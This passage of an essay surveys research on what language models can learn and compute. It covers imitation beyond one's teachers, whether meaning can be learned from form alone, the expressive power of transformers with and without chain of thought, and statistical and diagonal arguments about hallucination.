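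The experiment shows that a model can beat every player it imitates, but 1500 is an ordinary amateur rating, and the best humans play far better. The result shows only that a model can remove errors, and Zhang and colleagues say it is no evidence that models can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### When different people know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, examines ways a model can surpass the experts without voting. It drops the assumption that every expert answers every question equally often. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do and are right about it more often.

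Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If each wrote 90% of the text about their own field, a model imitating that text would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% at an ordinary temperature. It outscores both experts because it mostly imitates whichever one knows the subject. This also makes it less likely to repeat misconceptions that outsiders share, as long as outsiders write about the subject less often than specialists do.

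Abreu and colleagues tested these effects with a large set of facts about fictional entities, so that the models could not already know the answers. They created artificial experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, and trained models on paragraphs expressing those beliefs. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts kept to the subjects they knew, models became almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts.

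The hardest test required a model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, another might know which language people speak there, and the model had to name the language of the person's birthplace. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts and had practised on 80,000 combinations that each lay within one expert's knowledge. It still answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact in a chain of thought before answering, accuracy rose above 60%.

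So a model may know two facts and fail to connect them, especially if it has to answer immediately. This weakness is at least partly practical, since more examples and more room to work through the problem both helped. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) offers a broader explanation for uneven abilities: language models have more data than people but extrapolate less well, so they do better than people on common tasks and worse on rare ones.

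Learning from several good teachers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) describes coding models that got worse after training on the answers of three stronger AI systems. On competition problems, a model that learned from all three fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. That drop could be chance, since the figures would fit a fall from four solved problems to two out of 68, but the models also declined on an easier test.

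### What no processing of text can add

Joining facts and removing errors both make better use of information that the text already contains. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any such use can achieve. Let W be the state of the world, D the training text and M the trained model. If everything in M that depends on the world came through D, then

$$I(W;M) \le I(W;D)$$

Here I(W;D) is the mutual information between the world and the text, the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the world. Once you have the text, the model adds no information about the world, so the text and model together carry exactly I(W;D). The model alone cannot carry more than the two together, so it carries at most I(W;D).

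Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times in a locked room, and a text truthfully reports six of the results. The text carries six bits of information about the tosses, and no model that learns from it can have more, no matter how large the model is or how long its chain of thought. The model can assign the right probability to each of the other four tosses, but it cannot know how they landed.

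The inequality limits a model to the information in the whole text, which is much more than any one author knows. One paper may report that a drug lowers the level of a certain protein, and another that patients with some disease have too much of it. Together they suggest a treatment that neither set of researchers thought of. A model that proposes this treatment has added no information about the world. Somebody still has to test whether the drug works, and if the system can read the result of the trial, that result becomes part of D and raises the limit.

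The same inequality applies to people. A physicist who has read everything but has no access to instruments cannot tell which of two theories is true if both fit the literature equally well. Felin and Holweg's contrast between data and theory may describe a real difference in how people and models reason. Even so, a theory can help someone decide which observations to make, but it cannot supply the missing observations.

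### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Mathematics is different because a theorem already follows from its axioms. In Shannon's theory, which the inequality belongs to, someone who has the axioms gains zero bits from learning the theorem. Similarly, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so learning them adds zero bits for someone who knows the number. Finding them may still take work, which Shannon's measure doesn't include.

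Finzi and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor measure of what a real learner gains. Taken literally, it implies that mathematicians learn nothing when they prove theorems, and that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, learned almost nothing from playing. They propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. Consider every program P that can predict the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

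$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]$$

The term |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with the program's help. The length of the program that minimizes their sum is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that such a learner can extract. The remaining bits are what still looks random to it. The area between an actual network's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

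Finzi and colleagues illustrate the idea with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A short rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied one of three such rules 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the outcome. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as computing power increased, because the results contained complex patterns that the models could gradually learn. The three rules are equally short, and none of them adds information in Shannon's sense, but only rule 54 produced much structure to learn.

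A learner with limited computing time may also need concepts that are absent from the process that generated its data. Conway's Game of Life is a grid in which cells live or die by a few simple rules. A learner without enough time to apply the rules at every step does better to recognise the moving shapes called gliders, learn how fast they travel, and work out what happens when they collide. None of these concepts is in the rules. If the same is true of human writing, a model could form useful concepts that no writer had.

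This theory removes an objection to the idea that computation can create new knowledge, but it does not show that language models will create any. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be useless for a given task. Finzi and colleagues think the structure in a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they have not proved this.

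### Which kinds of novelty remain possible

A model that learns only from human writing cannot know facts that the writing leaves open. For example, if everything in the text is compatible with several outcomes of an untried experiment, the model can only give the probability of each. This is a theoretical limit, and it no longer applies once the system can make its own observations.

Simple models have been more accurate than each of their teachers under the right conditions, so the ceiling argument doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't rule out finding connections between separate pieces of writing, though the 34% result suggests that models can be bad at this. In principle, models can produce new proofs, algorithms and designs wherever reasoning alone can establish that they work. Whether a model can find them depends on how well it searches and how much computation it needs.

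New concepts are the least certain case. The Game of Life shows why a predictor might need them, but Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. A model might come up with a concept that explains existing observations better than any human theory. If a rival theory explained those observations equally well, the model would still need a new one to tell which theory was true.

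## Whether text alone can teach a model about the world

One premise of the ceiling argument is that a model can learn what people know from what they write. Some sceptics doubt this because a model trained on text never encounters the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". LeCun and Sutton make related arguments about the physical world and the consequences of actions.

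### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

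The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when similar words came up. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. A asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

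1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller add that such a system would fail a sensitive enough conversation test, because people constantly say new things about a changing world. They also say the amount of text makes no difference, so they are claiming a theoretical limit.

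The story makes one claim about reference and another about behaviour. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which follows almost directly from the setup. The second is that it would give useless advice, and here the evidence has gone against Bender and Koller. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give sensible advice in such cases. Post-training has helped them to answer helpfully, but most of their information about bears and sticks comes from text.

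Bender and Koller could reply that a model can give good advice about bears without understanding meaning. Similarly, they write that if a model trained on unpaired texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on paired examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. But if they explain every success by saying the task did not require meaning, their argument sets no limit on what a model can do. It then has little bearing on general intelligence, which is usually defined by performance.

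### What assertions reveal

Premise 3 is the one that needs proof. Bender and Koller's simplest example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model isn't given the programs' inputs or outputs, so they think it can't learn what running a program does. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify the result a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could use these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

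Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much such tests could teach. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" indicates that two expressions have the same value at that point. They represent this information as an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers:

$$\aleph_L(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in context } \kappa\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

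Here L is the language, e and e′ are two expressions, and κ is the surrounding text. The learner may make any finite number of queries about any pair of expressions in any context. Real text provides less information, because programmers assert only some of what is true and sometimes make mistakes. But the standard for success is strict, since the learner must compute a representation of each expression that shows, in every context and without error, which expressions are equal.

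It can always do this in languages where every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one has the same value. That string's position becomes the expression's representation, so two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

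The impossibility proof uses a family of languages in which a name can change its value with context. Each program sets a number n and then tests whether n is less than M, a number that the text never reveals and that may be infinite. Suppose the learner checks the test's result for several values of n, the largest being 1,000, and it is always true. Then M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. For n = 1,001, the test is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Wherever the learner stops checking, two such possibilities remain, and it will be wrong about one of them.

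This proof works because a finite number of observations cannot rule out infinitely many possibilities, a problem that is not specific to text. Someone who could run the programs but not look up M would see the same run of positive results and face the same uncertainty. The problem disappears if n has an upper limit, because the learner can then halve the range with each question, and about 20 questions are enough for numbers up to a million. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there. They also leave open what would happen if the learner could make occasional mistakes, as people do.

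### Finding entailment in the probabilities of sentences

A later paper with the same lead author reached a more positive result. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, studied entailment, the relation between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. They start with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences that he or she believes. If p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y, then

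$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy)=p(xx)$$

Everyone who believes "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so a speaker who has said the first sentence is as likely to say the second as to repeat the first. Only some of these speakers also believe "I have a dog", so they are less likely to say that next. A model that matched these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the information needed to tell which sentences entail which. The paper proves a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative without wasting words.

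It also estimates how much text someone would need to apply the test just by counting sentences. Testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. Testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. So the text contains the information in principle, but a learner has to generalise from far less of it than counting would require.

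Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a version of the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from other relations better than chance, and on the broadest collections of sentences, models that predicted text better also distinguished entailment better. The theory predicted that entailed sentences would be less likely to follow, because speakers would avoid saying what they had already implied. But entailed sentences were mostly more likely to follow, probably because real writers often repeat, summarise and explain.

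The theory described human writers badly, but text does carry traces of meaning, and models learn some of them. These traces are still relations between sentences, so the octopus could not use them to work out which object is a coconut.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Any collection of messages fits many theories about what its writers are discussing. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a short paper on teaching the debate, suggests that the octopus could prefer the simplest theory that explains the evidence, as scientists do. Astronomers could not touch or move the planets they studied, and Johannes Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. If the octopus noticed that some words appear more often at high tide, it might work out which words concern tides. It might then begin to interpret conversations about physics, using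 constants such as π as reference points.

Astronomers had an advantage because they knew their records described positions in the sky. Simplicity alone is also not a reliable guide. Guerzhoy notes that the simplest version of Copernicus's model, in which the planets move in plain circles around the sun, would have predicted their positions less accurately than the more complicated models of the time.

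Neural networks may already have the necessary preference for simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes this claim in its title, but also discusses how hard it is to justify the preference without circular reasoning. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) accepts that whether a learner can generalise from data depends on what our universe is like. This is equally true of human learners, so a critic needs a specific reason why the world's structure should be harder to recover from web text than from other observations. Guerzhoy also points out that Bender and Koller did not expect a model to learn arithmetic from text alone, but small transformers have since learned to add.

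A learner that favours simple explanations can recover a structure from text without learning which part of the world the structure describes. If it had only read about left and right, it might have the two reversed and never find out, because nearly everything it had read would also fit the reversed version. A labelled picture of a left hand would correct the mistake. Text alone may therefore leave out information that a small amount of other data can supply.

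### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun thinks the gap is enormous. As Hindustan Times reports, he puts all public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through vision in four years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the comparison implies that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

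LeCun used different figures in March 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he then put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of training text. In the newer version the two amounts are equal, but he draws the same conclusion, so it can't depend much on the ratio.

The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. High-definition video is nearly 190 megabytes a second before compression, but streaming services typically send it at less than 1 megabyte a second, because most pixels can be predicted from neighbouring pixels and the previous frame. Text can be compressed too, but it contains far more facts per byte. A sentence of about 30 bytes can state that water freezes at 0 °C, while a child could watch puddles freeze for years without learning the temperature.

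LeCun's answer to this, as Le (2025) summarises it in *Model Distillation*, is that a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs redundancy. It can learn nothing from random static, which has none. In a video of a falling cup, each frame helps to predict the next because the cup obeys the laws of motion. This is a good reason not to dismiss video as wasteful. It is also a reason not to judge data by its size in bytes, since a large file of static would teach the system nothing.

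People born blind receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes, yet blindness alone does not prevent them from developing normal intelligence. So normal intelligence does not require that much visual data. But blind people still hear, touch things and move about, so their example does not show that text would be enough.

When the podcast's host, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already highly compressed, LeCun replied that it is only an approximate description of what people perceive and imagine. If you picture a water bottle turning through 90 degrees, you use a mental model that doesn't depend on words. This is a better argument than the byte count, because LeCun identifies something that text might leave out. How much of such a model can be recovered from descriptions is an empirical question.

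### Predicting people and predicting events

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. An agent could use one to compare actions before choosing one. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that almost none of today's agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, can predict the outcomes of their actions.

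Sutton made a similar claim in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but not what will happen. He thinks that imitating people, who have a model of the world, does not give language models one of their own.

Patel replied that no system could imitate trillions of tokens of human writing without building a model of the world. He added that a chatbot will predict how a user is likely to respond if you ask it. Sutton accepted that it would answer the question, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised or change if something else happened. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction doesn't already work this way, with a guess followed by a correction. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, what the model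 should say, rather than a prediction of what the world will do in response.

Sutton is right about what the loss measures, but his contrast between predicting text and predicting events is too sharp. People write a great deal about what happened after someone did something, as in the results section of a scientific paper, and predicting such text means predicting the event. This fails where writers are mistaken or silent. If most people misremember how an experiment turned out, a good predictor of text will reproduce the error, whereas a system that ran the experiment would be corrected by the result.

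Sutton's remark about surprise concerns lasting change. An unexpected token does change a model's weights during training, so this objection is about when learning stops rather than what text contains. He also exempts mathematics, since it needs no observations.

### The board inside an Othello model

Researchers have tested whether a network trained only to predict sequences forms a model of whatever produced them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on records of Othello games, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip opposing discs they trap in a line. The model had to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as "D3, C5", without being given any information about the board or the rules.

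After a language model was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. On games that did begin with that move, the new version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

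The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the Othello model's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. A probe can sometimes find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to suit the new board, differing from its legal moves by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the change.

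Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same kind of model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using this distinction, a much simpler probe could read the board with over 99% accuracy.

These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained on form can learn only surface patterns. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board completely, the rules never change, and the model saw millions of games. Text about the physical world, by contrast, leaves out most details of any scene it describes.

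### Good orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' later positions.

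Newton's law of gravitation explains such paths by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had based its predictions on this law, teaching it to predict forces should have been easy. The researchers trained it further on a few examples and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The model seemed to rely on different rules of thumb for different cases.

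They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves. The training objective would lead one to expect this, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. The result is consistent with the earlier probes, which show that the information is present, but it suggests that a model may not build on this information when it learns a new task.

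An earlier study led by Vafa showed how such shortcuts fail. A transformer trained on taxi routes in New York gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained impossible roads. When they forced detours by closing 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

The data in the orbit experiment contained enough information for a better learner to have found Newton's law, since Newton derived it from the same kind of information. The result therefore does not prove that prediction cannot lead to understanding, though it is sometimes cited as proof. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, supports this reading. They had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to its training data so that small errors did not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses,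 as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit and developed internal representations of force. The limit came from how the original experiment set up the learning problem, though someone who did not already know Newton's law might not have known which changes to make.

### Models that also see and act

Bender and Koller state that their argument does not cover systems whose text comes with other information, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Premise 2 therefore does not hold for the many current models that also train on images and video. It also does not hold for models that write programs, run them and learn from the results, because these models receive the inputs and outputs that were missing from the Java example.

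LeCun's byte count also loses its force once developers add video, since he estimates that people upload 10¹⁴ bytes of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. But at a Paris conference in 2026, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he argued that current models lose most of what matters about the physical world by turning images into tokens and mixing them with text. He also thinks that predicting every pixel of a video does not work. When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict what the next painting looks like, so it produces a blurry average.

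His alternative, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, converts both the visible and missing parts of a scene into abstract representations and predicts one from the other. This lets it ignore the texture of the carpet and keep what matters, such as that a dropped bottle falls. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system of this type, combines internet-scale video with a small amount of robot data, according to the summary quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Its developers at Meta used over a million hours of video but less than 62 hours of robot recordings, after which robot arms in two new laboratories could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. So a model can learn most of what it needs for a simple physical task through passive observation.

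Training on web text helps robots too. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on web text and images and trained it further to output movements for a robot arm. This is like letting the octopus visit the island after years of reading messages. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although its robot training had included no such instruction. It had learned from the web that dinosaurs are extinct, and the further training connected that knowledge to objects and movements.

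General-purpose robots remain well behind chatbots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot built on a similar model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it often made mistakes. LeCun said in 2026 that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. He sees this as evidence against the whole approach of building on language models. The lack of such machines does show that training on text has not been enough for them to act well in the world. But robots also need good hands, fast reactions and recordings of movement, which are much scarcer than text, so we cannot tell from their slow progress whether the language model is what is holding them back.

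## What the mathematical impossibility proofs show

Four especially common sceptical arguments concern computation and error rather than what a model can learn from text, and they would apply even if the web contained everything a model needs to know. All four are mathematical, so it matters whether their assumptions fit the systems people use and whether the same limits apply to people.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

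A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers and then outputs one token. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, so a longer text requires more parallel computation but doesn't increase the number of sequential steps.

Computer scientists describe computations of this shape as circuits, which are networks of simple units called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so even a very large circuit of this kind finishes in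 a fixed number of steps, however long the input is.

TC⁰ is a fairly large class. It includes parity, which perceptrons with limited detectors could not compute but a TC⁰ circuit can compute in a few rounds. In one row of n gates, the first outputs 1 if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. If exactly m inputs are on, the first m gates output 1, and adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. Multiplying two long numbers is also in TC⁰, so the limits of TC⁰ don't explain why a model has difficulty with long multiplication.

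*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that in a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Logarithmic precision is enough to identify any position in the text, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of such results usually build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connect these circuits. The hardest operation is averaging information from many positions, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of rounds, however many positions there are. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth.

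Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller, a transformer cannot solve some familiar reasoning problems in one pass, such as working out what follows from a long list of if-then rules or deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their negative results concern exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve short cases. Their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

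### Following the cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction is one of the 60 rearrangements possible by repeatedly rotating three cups at a time. The task is to give the final arrangement. This is easy for anyone who writes down the arrangement after each instruction, but complexity theorists expect that no circuit of fixed depth can do it for lists of every length.

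*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to make a stronger claim about average performance. As the list grows, the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach falls to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This claim also rests on an unproven conjecture, because a proof that fixed-depth circuits can't follow the cups would show that TC⁰ is smaller than P. But the result removes the objection that such theorems matter only to someone who wants perfect answers.

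They tested the prediction on small transformers, most with four layers, using lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that learned to write down each intermediate arrangement solved lists of every length. Erasing this working before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance. Models that learned to answer directly were accurate only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

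The number of layers needed may grow very slowly, though. Any two neighbouring instructions can be merged into one, so a circuit can merge them all in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 7 rounds for 128 instructions and 20 for a million. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that transformers can handle every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the longest input. A large model might therefore have enough layers for any list that fits in its context window. The paper also reports that transformers are hard to train on such tasks, so the obstacle in practice may be learning the method rather than having enough layers to carry it out. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the if-then rules problem.

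People are also bad at following a long shuffle at a glance, but the theorem doesn't apply to them, because signals in a brain can loop for as long as someone keeps thinking. A language model gets something similar from a chain of thought.

### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought feeds the result of each pass through the model into the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much this adds to what the model can compute depends on the chain's length. The table combines the paper's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, where n is the length of the question in tokens.

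| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Parity |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and some others | Following the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Drawing conclusions from if-then rules |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can compute | Running any program |

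The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. The text generated so far serves as the tape. Each new token records the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to find the machine's current position. It then looks back to the last time the machine was at that position and reads the symbol the machine wrote there.

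These results assume a simplified form of attention and a slight change to a standard component. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may fail to find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for the number of steps some problems need is probably too expensive in practice. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more in roughly (n + t)² steps, so a problem that takes exponential time on a computer needs an exponentially long chain of thought. That limit applies to every known kind of computer and, as far as anyone knows, to people.

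Some evidence suggests that today's models depend on their chains. In a study by He and colleagues, erasing the chains of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy on problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME, by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in a chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. Nobody knows how many of these problems a fixed-depth circuit could solve, and part of the drop may have occurred because the models had learned to answer after a chain and were in an unfamiliar situation without one. The experiment with the cups is easier to interpret because theory predicts the accuracy.

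Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that their result might point to a basic weakness of scaling. Transformers are practical to train at huge scale because they process all positions at once, and any equally parallel design would have similar limits. A chain of thought avoids part of this trade-off. A model can still process all positions together when it learns from finished text, including worked solutions. It has to work one token at a time only when generating an answer, which makes the answer slower and more expensive.

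### One fixed model with a limited window

The positive results assume that the context window or the precision grows with the problem. A real model has a fixed window and fixed precision, and Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such a model's power depends heavily on the software that selects the text for its window.

If this software replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, the system has only a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot check whether arbitrarily long strings are palindromes or arbitrarily long additions are correct. If the software puts each new token at the end of a queue and moves the window along by one token, the system can do whatever a computer can do with memory proportional to the length of the input. If the model can also read from and write to an external memory, the system can in principle compute anything a computer can.

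A fixed memory is a weak restriction when the memory is large, because each extra bit doubles the number of states the system can be in. A laptop with no external storage also has a fixed memory, as does a person without pen and paper. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that with a common 16-bit number format, their constructions would work for context windows of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

Cui and colleagues also note that if the software can run Python programs, the system can compute anything computable, whatever model it contains. Even a system with a useless model would count as a universal computer. So sceptics and optimists can conclude little from whether transformers are universal computers.

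### Why every model on a list must err

In 2024, Xu and co-authors argued that language models will inevitably hallucinate, or confidently produce false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument, which uses a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets.

Suppose a computer program can list all the models in some class, such as all transformers. List all possible questions too, and assume for simplicity that each has the answer yes or no. Now define a "truth" by going down the diagonal of the table and reversing each answer:

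| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

The proofs show that, in a list of all the models in a class, model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on without end. Having one model check another doesn't help if the class includes such combinations, because the combination is then also on the list and is wrong about its own question.

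Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model can be made to err on infinitely many questions. The claim is true, but their printed proof contains a slip, since its formula selects each model only once instead of infinitely often. The proof works if one reverses the answers of model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

The proof starts from a list of models and constructs a truth on which each of them fails. Nothing connects this truth with chemistry, law or any other subject people ask about. Each model may fail only on nonsense strings that nobody would type. The proof also doesn't show that any question is too hard for every model, since model 2 may well answer the question that model 1 gets wrong. The constructed truth is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly.

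Another proof uses a real problem, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can always answer it correctly. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So any such model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

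These proofs would also apply to people, if a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning. No mathematician can decide for every program whether it halts, and we don't usually take this as evidence that mathematicians lack general intelligence. Mathematicians can also decline to answer, and so can a model. It could avoid errors about halting by outputting "it halts" only after running the program to its end, and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer reveals the model's incompleteness. That is true, but a model can be incomplete without making things up.

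### Rare facts and the option of not answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and co-authors, 2025) gives a statistical account of hallucination that applies much more closely to everyday errors. It starts from the idea that generating only true statements is at least as hard as recognising which statements are true. If a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from plausible false ones, it will sometimes generate the false ones.

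Birthdays are a good example because they can't be worked out from other facts about a person. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. The share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of the share missing from the text, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species once each has probably missed many others. Kalai and co-authors conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

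This result assumes that the base model is well calibrated (roughly, that its probabilities match how often things are true) and that it answers rather than saying it doesn't know. More text would help only if it repeated the rare facts. People can't guess strangers' birthdays either, but they usually say they don't know. Kalai and co-authors argue that a complete system could also say this, so hallucination is not inevitable. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful.

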